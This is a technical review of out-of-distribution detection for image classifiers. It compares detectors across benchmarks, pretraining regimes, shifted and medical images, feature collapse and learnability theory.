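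Results for CLIP are less encouraging. *In or Out?* also tested it without training on ImageNet, by comparing each image's feature with CLIP's features for the names of the ImageNet classes. This did worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, although it handled the simple synthetic images well. After fine-tuning, the relative Mahalanobis distance still worked better with features from the transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K than with CLIP's image features.

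Fine-tuning can matter as much as the size of the pretraining set. Ren and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance did poorly on a large pretrained transformer until they fine-tuned the network on the ID classes. A general-purpose network represents many differences between images that have nothing to do with the user's classes, so an unfamiliar truck may lie no further from the training data than a familiar object photographed in an unusual setting.

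### Has the network already trained on the unknown classes?

Large pretrained networks make it unclear which images count as "unknown". The backbone may have trained on thousands of pictures of an object that isn't among the classifier's classes. Zhang and colleagues require the classifier to train only on in-distribution images but make exceptions for CLIP and DINOv2. Krumpl and colleagues excluded networks trained on anything beyond ImageNet-1K.

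The overlap is clearest for ImageNet-21K, the source of the images in both ImageNet-O and SSB-hard. A network pretrained on it may have been trained on the test classes with their labels, and even on some of the test images. A high score could then result from the network having learned those classes in pretraining, which would not help it detect objects from classes absent from its pretraining data.

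Wang and colleagues' results don't show an obvious advantage of this kind. ViM's AUROC was 8.7 points higher with the pretrained ViT than with BiT on ImageNet-O, but it was also 10.1 points higher on iNaturalist and 6.1 points higher on OpenImage-O. This is only a rough check, because the two networks differ in architecture, scores near 100% have less room to rise, and ImageNet-21K contains plants too.

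*In or Out?* tested the objection more directly by checking whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more with NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than with those that don't. It found no substantial difference. Pretraining therefore seems to improve detection mainly by producing better general features, at least for this kind of network and test set.

Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that it will be detected either. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of NINCO's photographs of Galápagos fur seals as fur seals, and only 6% as sea lions. When the ID set was ImageNet-1K, which includes sea lions but not fur seals, the Mahalanobis detector on a pretrained ViT accepted 98% of the same photographs as ID. A network of this type can learn the distinction, but fine-tuning may remove it from the features, or the Mahalanobis distance may give it too little weight.

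Deployed systems use pretrained networks, so a benchmark score that benefits from pretraining on objects like the outliers is still relevant to some users. A company that sorts photographs of its own products needs to flag everything else, and it doesn't matter whether the network has trained on cats. The score is relevant to that company provided its outliers are common objects like those in the benchmark. Someone looking for a manufacturing defect that nobody has photographed before can't rely on the network having seen it. Testing for that case requires outliers that were certainly absent from the pretraining data, which outside researchers can't check for CLIP because its training images are not public.

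## Do the results hold for changed conditions and specialist data?

The results often don't hold. Most detectors lose more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet when familiar objects appear under new conditions, and on medical images many detectors that use only the class scores do no better than guessing.

### Familiar objects under new conditions

The standard test in OpenOOD v1.5 compares ordinary ID images with OOD images. Zhang and colleagues also ran a full-spectrum version, which adds images with a covariate shift to the ID side. These images still show known classes, such as a blurred or redrawn dog, so a detector is penalised if it gives them higher outlier scores than it gives unknown objects.

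The table gives AUROC for three detectors on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50. SHE stores a template feature for each class and compares the input's feature with it, so it is related to the Gaussian and nearest-neighbour detectors. GradNorm uses gradients with respect to the last layer's weights.

| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
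| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |

MSP falls from first to last of the three methods on near-OOD images. SHE's performance drops less than MSP's on both groups, so comparing features doesn't necessarily hurt performance here.

The full-spectrum AUROC is an average of the results for ordinary and altered ID images, weighted by their numbers. If half of the ID images were altered, MSP's 60.8% would be the average of 76.0% on the ordinary images and 45.6% on the altered ones. In more than half of comparisons, MSP would then score an altered image of a known object as more likely to be OOD than a near-OOD image.

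Zhang and colleagues object to such alarms because a person would still recognise the dog, and because flagging it wastes the classifier's ability to cope with unusual pictures. But the network's accuracy on ID images also falls, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so many of the alarms would stop a wrong answer. The extra mistakes explain only part of MSP's decline. Krumpl and colleagues' figures for correctly classified and misclassified images (90.7% and 67.7%) would give an AUROC of 80% at the lower accuracy, a fall of 5 points, whereas the actual falls were 13 and 15 points. The network probably also gives a blurred dog a lower top probability than a clear one, even when it classifies the blurred dog correctly.

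MOS, which trains the network to sort images into broad groups and then into classes, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. AugMix training raised SHE's full-spectrum result on near-OOD images from 61.2% to 69.7%, the highest that Zhang and colleagues report, but left its far-OOD result at 83%. AugMix trains the network on altered images, so such images naturally look less unusual later.

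Large pretrained networks may help for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary ImageNet classifier, all with the same transformer architecture. CLIP was clearly better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD images in both the standard and the full-spectrum test, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed. A linear classifier on top of DINOv2 was better in every case.

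### Why a distance score rejects altered images

The distance between two features depends on all their differences, including those that don't matter for the class. Suppose each feature has two values, the first for a dog-like shape and the second for fur. Training photographs of dogs have the feature (4, 3), a drawing of a dog has (4, 0) because it shows no fur, and a photograph of an unknown furry animal has (3, 4).

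| Input | Normalised feature | Distance from the training dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a dog, ID | (1, 0) | 0.63 |
| Unknown animal, OOD | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 |

The nearest-neighbour detector ranks the drawing as more of an outlier than the unknown animal. If the "dog" logit equals the first value, it is 4 for the drawing and 3 for the unknown animal, so a logit-based score would rank them correctly.

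The Mahalanobis distance can make this worse. If nearly all the training photographs are sharp, their features may vary little in the direction that blur moves them. If the variance in that direction is 0.01, a shift of only 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares how detectors respond to changes of style and changes of class. Its dataset contains 31,807 photographs from 637 unknown classes, chosen to look much like ImageNet photographs. The comparison set, ImageNet-R, contains drawings and other artistic versions of known classes. A separate self-supervised network measured how far the images in each set lie from ImageNet. At similar distances, the detectors reacted more strongly to changes of style than to changes of class. In one example, zooming a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but lowered the image's normality ranking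 among the *ImageNet-OOD* images by 38.4% with ViM and 39.6% with ReAct, though a single photograph doesn't show how common such drops are.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports results more favourable to detectors. It divided ImageNet-21K into subsets by the size of their semantic shift (change of meaning) and covariate shift (change of appearance), and tested detectors on a ResNet-50. Semantic shift was the main influence on most detectors' performance, and detection worked best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift small. If detectors reacted mainly to appearance, a large covariate shift should have made the OOD images easier to detect. The two studies may disagree because ImageNet-21K consists mostly of photographs, which differ less in style from ImageNet-1K than drawings do.

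### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD*, a medical-imaging benchmark from 2025, has three parts, each with its own classifier.

| Part | ID images | Changed conditions | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Microscope images from one type of tumour | Other scanners or staining | Other types of tumour, some from dogs | Cells with another stain, needle samples |
| Surgery | Video frames from gallbladder operations | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
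| Brain | One type of MRI scan, healthy or Alzheimer's disease | Another type of MRI, another scanner | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI of hearts and abdomens |

Detectors that use features did best on all three. The table gives the mean AUROC for each type of detector.

| What the detector uses | Cells | Surgery | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 66.1% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Features and class scores | 57.2% | 50.7% | 69.9% |
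| Class scores | 55.8% | 49.5% | 52.1% |

The number of classes may explain part of the gap. The brain classifier only separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, so its two logits can preserve very little of the information in its features, much less than the logits of a classifier with 1,000 classes.

The ranking of individual detectors also changes. On the stroke and tumour scans, the two hardest brain sets, the best detector was the Mahalanobis version that combines several layers, with an AUROC of 98.5% on strokes and almost 100% on tumours. In OpenOOD v1.5 the same method scored 49.7% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, no better than guessing. ViM came second on the brain scans (98.2% and 97.0%), followed by Residual and the plain Mahalanobis distance. None of the activation-shaping methods that lead on ImageNet was among the top four. Detectors that use both features and class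 scores had a low average, but ViM's high scores show that they differ widely.

The near-perfect brain results may overstate how well these detectors recognise disease. The stroke and tumour scans come from different collections than the ID scans, and another team had already processed the tumour scans. *OpenMIBOOD* takes steps to avoid accidental differences, such as realigning scans from one machine and cropping black borders from the surgical videos. But early layers respond to simple image properties, so a detector that uses them could be detecting the source of a scan rather than a stroke. It couldn't rely on that difference in a hospital looking for unexpected diseases in scans from its own machine.

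*OpenMIBOOD* also appears to treat images from changed conditions as inputs to flag, since it counts them with the OOD images when comparing the number of OOD and ID images. This reverses the full-spectrum test and would reward a detector for reacting to a new scanner. In medicine this can be reasonable, because a diagnosis based on images from an unfamiliar scanner may be unreliable.

The ID test sets are small, with 251 cell images, 427 surgical frames and 181 brain scans. All 427 frames come from one operation, so the surgical results could change considerably with another patient.

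### Detection depends on the colour of an artefact

A classifier may base its decision on one part of an image, such as a surgical instrument or a skin lesion, while the unusual object lies elsewhere. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that hard-to-detect artefacts are usually easier to catch if they resemble the part the classifier relies on. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

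The study covers 40 detectors with 3,795 combinations of settings, on seven benchmarks and three network architectures. In the main experiment, the classifier learned to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. The detector then had to flag photographs that contained them. Under the label rule, these photographs are still ID because the lesion's diagnosis hasn't changed. But Anthony and colleagues count them as OOD because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9.

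Red ink, which is close in colour to skin lesions, was easier to detect than green, purple or black ink. Nearest neighbours on a ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 85.6% for red ink and 70.1% for the other colours. GradNorm's AUROC fell only from 75.6% to 72.4%, so it was 10 points behind nearest neighbours on red ink but about 2 points ahead on the other colours.

The 17 feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 points across the ink marks and colour charts when the colour was unlike the lesion's. The 13 detectors that Anthony and colleagues call confidence-based, which include ViM, lost an average of 1.5 points. A small loss doesn't mean a detector performs well, and detectors that did better on similar colours tended to lose slightly more. Only one of the 40 detectors, which tries to reconstruct the image with a diffusion model, showed no drop on any of the three skin-lesion tests.

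Red ink might differ from black ink in other ways, such as where doctors draw with it. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts in the photographs without changing their position or texture. Most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours.

Anthony and colleagues tested the cause more directly with chest X-rays. The classifier was trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the artefact was a square covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. This time, AUROC was 4.3 points lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the networks learned.

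The effect also appeared in photographs of pills and metal nuts, where the OOD images contained ink marks. The table gives AUROC for marks of similar and dissimilar colour.

| Detector | Pills, similar | Pills, dissimilar | Nuts, similar | Nuts, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 93.3% | 86.2% | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Residual | 86.1% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 70.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 71.9% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 58.3% |
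| ReAct | 83.7% | 80.0% | 59.4% | 45.9% |
| MSP | 78.5% | 78.3% | 58.8% | 45.3% |

There were only 18 OOD images of pills and 16 of nuts, split between the two colour groups. Anthony and colleagues averaged over 25 training runs, which reduces the influence of any single network but can't make up for so few images. They also report each detector at its best settings, which a user couldn't identify without examples of the artefacts.

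### Can removing some directions fix the problem?

Anthony and colleagues looked for an explanation in the principal directions of the training features. In the skin-lesion network, directions that better separated similar from dissimilar ink colours tended to have larger variance (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to such directions, so it can miss a large shift in colour.

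This explanation doesn't fit the nearest-neighbour method, which doesn't divide by the variance but had the largest average drop in the table. The training features may be widely spread along these directions, so that an input that shifts along them can still land close to a stored feature.

The proposed remedy is to remove the directions that carry the colour difference. The user collects example artefacts, sorts them by colour, and finds the five principal directions that best separate the two groups. If the columns of U are these directions, the corrected feature is

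x′ = x − UUᵀx.

For example, if U contained only the second of three coordinates, (3, 4, 2) would become (3, 0, 2). The detector then uses the corrected features. Anthony and colleagues chose the directions using colour charts and tested them on ink. The gap between colours shrank for several feature-based detectors. The method worked on a new kind of artefact, but in the same skin-lesion data and for the same colour problem. Removing directions could also make the detector miss outliers that differ from the training data only in those directions.

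Randomly changing the colours of the training images worked less reliably. The stronger version narrowed the gap for nearest neighbours from about 15 points to 10, but it widened the gap for another feature-based detector and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

### Can a user choose the right detector in advance?

The best detector can depend on the type of outlier, even for a single network. Zhang and colleagues tried three simple scores on a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face. MSP had an AUROC of 58.4% on textures and 39.7% on scenes, while energy had 45.3% and 63.7%. A user would have to know which kind of outlier to expect before choosing between them.

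In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) found larger reversals between natural and medical images. They used the same frozen CLIP network throughout, with a linear classifier on top for MSP and energy. The natural ID images came from 100 ImageNet classes. In the medical images, five tissue types were ID and three others were OOD. The table gives AUROC.

| OOD test | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
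| iNaturalist | 87.9% | 98.5% | 93.1% |
| Textures | 94.6% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| Bowel tissue | 29.9% | 43.6% | 79.6% |
| Bowel tissue, other scanners and sites | 34.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| Stomach tissue | 40.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Energy is the best of the three on natural images but worse than guessing on the first tissue set, where the Mahalanobis distance still works fairly well. On stomach tissue, none of the three works well.

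SABRE tries to solve this by measuring the detectors on a small labelled sample from the new setting. If a detector has an AUROC of A on that sample (as a fraction), its weight is

w = max(0, 2A − 1).

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets no weight. Language models then choose up to three of nine detectors for each image, and the system takes a weighted average of the chosen detectors' scores. The nine include the Mahalanobis distance but neither nearest neighbours nor ViM.

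| Method on bowel tissue | Detectors used per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest detector on its own | 1.0 | 79.9% |
| All nine, measured weights | 9.0 | 78.7% |
| Random choice, measured weights | 2.3 | 76.6% |
| SABRE | 2.6 | 76.3% |
| All nine, equal weights | 9.0 | 68.6% |

The weights account for the improvement, since choosing detectors at random worked as well as letting language models choose them. The labelled sample already gives an AUROC for every detector, so a user could take the one with the highest value, although Wisell and Sekeh say that a deployed system can't identify the best single detector in advance. If the sample ranked the detectors correctly, using only the top one would take less computation than SABRE and be more accurate.

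The sample normally contained 150 images, half of them OOD, although 50 were enough in one test. Its outliers came from the same three tissue types as the test outliers. The experiment therefore shows that a user can choose a detector for types of outlier they have already seen, which is much easier than choosing one for unknown types.

The network also affects how much choosing a detector can help. With a larger CLIP network, even the worst detector on bowel tissue scored 49.6%, so none was clearly worse than guessing. With BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and captions, SABRE reached 92.5%. Even without the measured weights, the language models' choices reached 83.7% on BiomedCLIP, compared with 76.3% for the full system on the general-purpose network.

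## Is distance in feature space the right thing to measure?

A feature-based detector measures how unusual an input's features are, not whether the input belongs to an unknown class. A drawing of a dog can have unusual features even if the classifier was trained on dogs, and an unfamiliar animal can have the same features as a familiar one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that changing the distance or score cannot fix this mismatch. Training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what sets unknown classes apart.

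The objection also applies to detectors that use class scores, because these detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty among the known classes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty is appropriate even though the photographs are ID. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with the unknown classes of *ImageNet-OOD*, the class-score detectors had an AUROC of only about 60%.

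### Feature collapse

Suppose two measurements describe an animal, snout length and tail bushiness. Cats measure (2, 3), dogs (8, 3) and a fox (8, 9). Cats and dogs have the same tail value, so a classifier needs only snout length to separate them, and training may discard the tail measurement. If it does, the dogs and the fox have the same feature value, 8, and any outlier score based on distance in that feature is the same for both. With both measurements, the fox would be 6 away from the dogs.

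This is feature collapse, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes as a network mapping OOD inputs to regions of feature space that ID inputs occupy. ViM can recover information that the logits discard only if the features still contain it.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. The network was 95% accurate, but the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats when plotted along the two main directions. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. High accuracy doesn't rule out such overlap. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) makes the same point with networks that perform equally well on a toy dataset, although the features of one have collapsed.

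One remedy is to train the network to preserve distances. For any two inputs x and x′, the features f(x) and f(x′) should satisfy

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖,

where a and b are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse. If a is 0.5, a fox that differs from every dog by at least 6 must have a feature at least 3 away from theirs.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) enforces these limits with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation limits how much the layer's weights can stretch a difference between two inputs. If the learned part of a layer multiplies differences by at most 0.5, at least half of the original difference remains after the addition.

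*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance between inputs is hard to choose for high-dimensional data such as images. A dog photograph shifted by a few pixels can differ from the original in thousands of pixel values, yet a classifier should treat the two alike. In the experiments of *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), the constraints reduced collapse and improved detection on simple tasks, but brought no significant improvement on more complex ones.

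### The useful directions depend on the outlier

Even when the features contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, a detector has to find it among hundreds of directions. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters on two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. They computed the principal directions of the ID and OOD features together, kept between 32 and 256 of them, and chose the number that gave the highest AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

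This way of choosing directions wouldn't work in a real detector, because it requires the outliers. Directions chosen for one kind of outlier also don't carry over to another. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for *ImageNet-OOD* improved detection on that dataset but made it considerably worse on textures and iNaturalist.

A better model of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ID values follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data would score each input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. Using the value itself as the score gives 92%, because large negative values are almost always ID. The second score does better only because it uses information about where the OOD data lie.

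Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in the features of a ResNet-50. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix of the Gaussian detector with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. As they did so, the Gaussian fitted the ID data less well, but the detector's AUROC on *ImageNet-OOD* rose steadily.

### How can defenders reply?

Distance in feature space is not the same as class membership, but it can still be useful for detecting outliers. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector caught most textures on an ordinary ImageNet network, which helps if the user expects similar outliers. It missed most of the Places images, though, so an input it accepts may still be unfamiliar. These results justify using such a detector as one safeguard among several, but not relying on it to catch every unknown object.

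Defenders can also question how much of the error is unavoidable. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and called its remaining error "irreducible" for any feature-based method. A linear classifier can't establish that limit, because it can only use a direction along which OOD inputs have larger values than ID inputs. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, outliers lay on both sides of the known classes. A linear score would do no better than guessing there, but the relative Mahalanobis distance separated the groups perfectly. Features can overlap badly, as the cats and dogs above show, but the linear test may overstate how often they do.

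The networks in the clearest failures were also trained on only two or three classes. A network trained on more varied images has to keep more information, and Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally improves detection. They still found a large gap between the best detector and the linear classifier, even with the largest DINOv2 network. With that network, the linear classifier itself had an error of more than 5% on *ImageNet-OOD*.

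The alternatives require the same missing information. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but by Bayes' rule this probability depends on where OOD inputs lie. The nearest-neighbour optimality theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that OOD inputs are evenly spread.

Training with examples of outliers doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unknown". It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown, but not hamsters or mice. The objection is correct about what features can guarantee, but it doesn't lead to a detector that works without some assumption about the outliers.

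### Do detectors notice something new or something missing?

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, suggest why detectors often work despite this problem. They hypothesize that the detector that uses the largest logit responds mainly to the absence of familiar features. For example, an unknown animal may activate the features for dog ears and dog fur less than a dog would, which lowers the "dog" logit even if no special "unknown" feature activates.

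A logit could also fall because the unknown object activates features that count against the class. To separate the two explanations, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and dogs, and tested it on seven others. They blurred the object in each known image while leaving the background sharp. If blurring lowered a feature's value, the feature responded to the object.

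They then measured how much each kind of feature contributed to the low logits of unknown objects. In the image with the lowest top logit, weaker activation of features that normally support the class reduced the logit by 6.2, and the other features that respond to the object reduced it by a total of 1.3. Over all 857 images of unknown objects, the supporting features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score, while features that lower the class's logit when active contributed almost nothing. This is good evidence for the hypothesis on that network.

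A second experiment supports the idea that the learned features limit detection. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as unknown, detection by the largest logit had an AUROC of 75.7%. Training on the other 80 classes as well raised it to 88.6%, although the detector still used only the logits of the ten known classes. The 80 extra classes also came from CIFAR-100, so the gain might be smaller for outliers less similar to them.

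The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when a known object is partly hidden. Blurring the known objects cut the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. Unknown objects may go undetected because they strongly activate the familiar features. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently misclassifies a new category as a similar known one. Deliberately altered inputs can also cause errors in feature-based detectors.

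The hypothesis doesn't apply equally to every distance. Suppose a dog has the feature vector (8, 4) and an unknown animal has (4, 2), so both familiar features are half as active. A logit that adds the two values falls from 12 to 6. But after normalisation the two vectors are identical, so the nearest-neighbour distance between them is zero. A distance can also react to unusually high activity if the network has a feature that responds to the new object.

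OOD photographs don't always activate features weakly either. Müller and Hein found that they often have longer feature vectors than ID photographs. The absence of familiar features may explain many detections, but not all of them.

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the largest logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit depends only on the features relevant to its class. On the easier of their two ImageNet tests, the largest logit had an AUROC of 81.8% and the Mahalanobis distance 63.5%. On the harder one, the figures were 73.2% and 51.5%. These results are stronger evidence against the plain Mahalanobis distance than against distances in general, since the relative version did far better than the plain one in OpenOOD v1.5.

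### What the learnability theorems prove

Formal results also show this dependence on assumptions. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether an algorithm that sees only ID data can learn to detect OOD inputs. They call detection learnable if, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given collection, the algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error possible for its type of classifier as the training set grows.

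Detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. If the same image can come from either, accepting it causes errors on OOD inputs and flagging it causes errors on ID inputs. The better choice depends on how common each kind of input is, which a detector can't learn from ID data.

The theorems also cover some collections without overlap. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the training examples are 1, 2 and 3. Then 2.5 could be an ID input that hasn't appeared yet or an outlier. Both possibilities fit the training data, so no algorithm can be right in both cases. More data narrows the gaps between examples, but there is always another possible distribution whose outliers lie in the gaps that remain.

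Fang and colleagues prove this second result for sets of classifiers that have limited complexity, can accept unlimited numbers of inputs and can flag any given input. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it holds without those restrictions. It also holds if the amount of training data needed can vary between pairs of distributions.

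Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection becomes learnable if every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from all possible ID inputs. An algorithm that accepts everything within τ of a training example then never accepts an OOD input, and it accepts nearly all ID inputs as the training set grows. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and threshold τ. With τ = 0.4 and the training examples 1, 2 and 3, it accepts 2.3 and flags 2.5. If 2.5 is ID, more training data will eventually correct the mistake.

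The guarantee requires a gap in the space where the detector measures distance, and feature collapse can remove that gap, as it did for the fox. Even a gap may not be enough in practice, because covering the ID region of a high-dimensional space could take far more examples than any dataset contains.

A detector can work well in practice despite the impossibility theorems, which concern guarantees over whole collections of distributions. A user faces only one ID distribution and a limited range of outliers, so the detector doesn't need to work everywhere. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the outliers differ clearly from the ID data in meaning and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of their paper, extends the theory to functions that rank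 inputs and finds that learning to rank also requires special conditions.

### Does moving features towards the known classes help?

Some detectors, such as ReAct, change an input's features before scoring them. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, study the intuitive idea of moving each feature towards the known classes. If ID features move closer than OOD features do, the two groups should become easier to separate.

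The method stores a few normalised training features for each class. It moves the input's feature towards them in small steps and records the highest closeness to any class along the way, so the recorded closeness is never lower than the starting closeness. But AUROC depends on how the detector ranks ID inputs against OOD inputs, and that ranking can get worse even when every ID input looks more normal. Suppose an ID input has a closeness of 0.60 and an OOD input 0.55. If movement raises these to 0.70 and 0.75, the detector wrongly ranks the OOD input as more normal than the ID input.

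If there are no ties, the effect on AUROC is exactly

change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled,

where each pair consists of one ID and one OOD input. If movement corrects 5% of pairs and spoils 8%, the AUROC falls by 3 points.

In the first version of the method, several classes attract each feature at once and can pull it away from its closest class. Wang and Xiao fixed this by moving each feature only towards its currently closest class. They chose five steps using ImageNet-1K data, then used the same rule on the other datasets. The table gives AUROC on validation images.

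| ID dataset | Before movement | After movement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.1% | 87.5% |

AUROC fell in all nine runs on the three other datasets, although moving the features never changed which class was closest. The losses are small, but they show that moving features towards the right class isn't enough to improve detection.

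For a very small change, only pairs with nearly equal scores can switch order. If η is the size of the change, Wang and Xiao show that, under certain smoothness conditions,

rate of change of AUROC with η = p₀ × average of (ID gain − OOD gain) over tied pairs,

where p₀ is the density of pairs at a tie and a gain is the rate at which an input's closeness rises. The average over all pairs can point the wrong way, because most pairs are too far apart to switch.

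They tested this with a different small change to the features. The average over the closest 5% of pairs correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs predicted a rise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where AUROC fell on average. Those falls were less than 0.03 points, so the test is weak evidence about larger changes. The test also requires examples of OOD inputs, which may not resemble the outliers that appear in use.

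Wang and Xiao also prove that no such change can be safe against every kind of outlier. If it reverses the order of any two inputs, it lowers the AUROC when the one that originally looked more normal is ID and the other is OOD. The AUROC stays the same if the change reverses no pairs and creates no ties.
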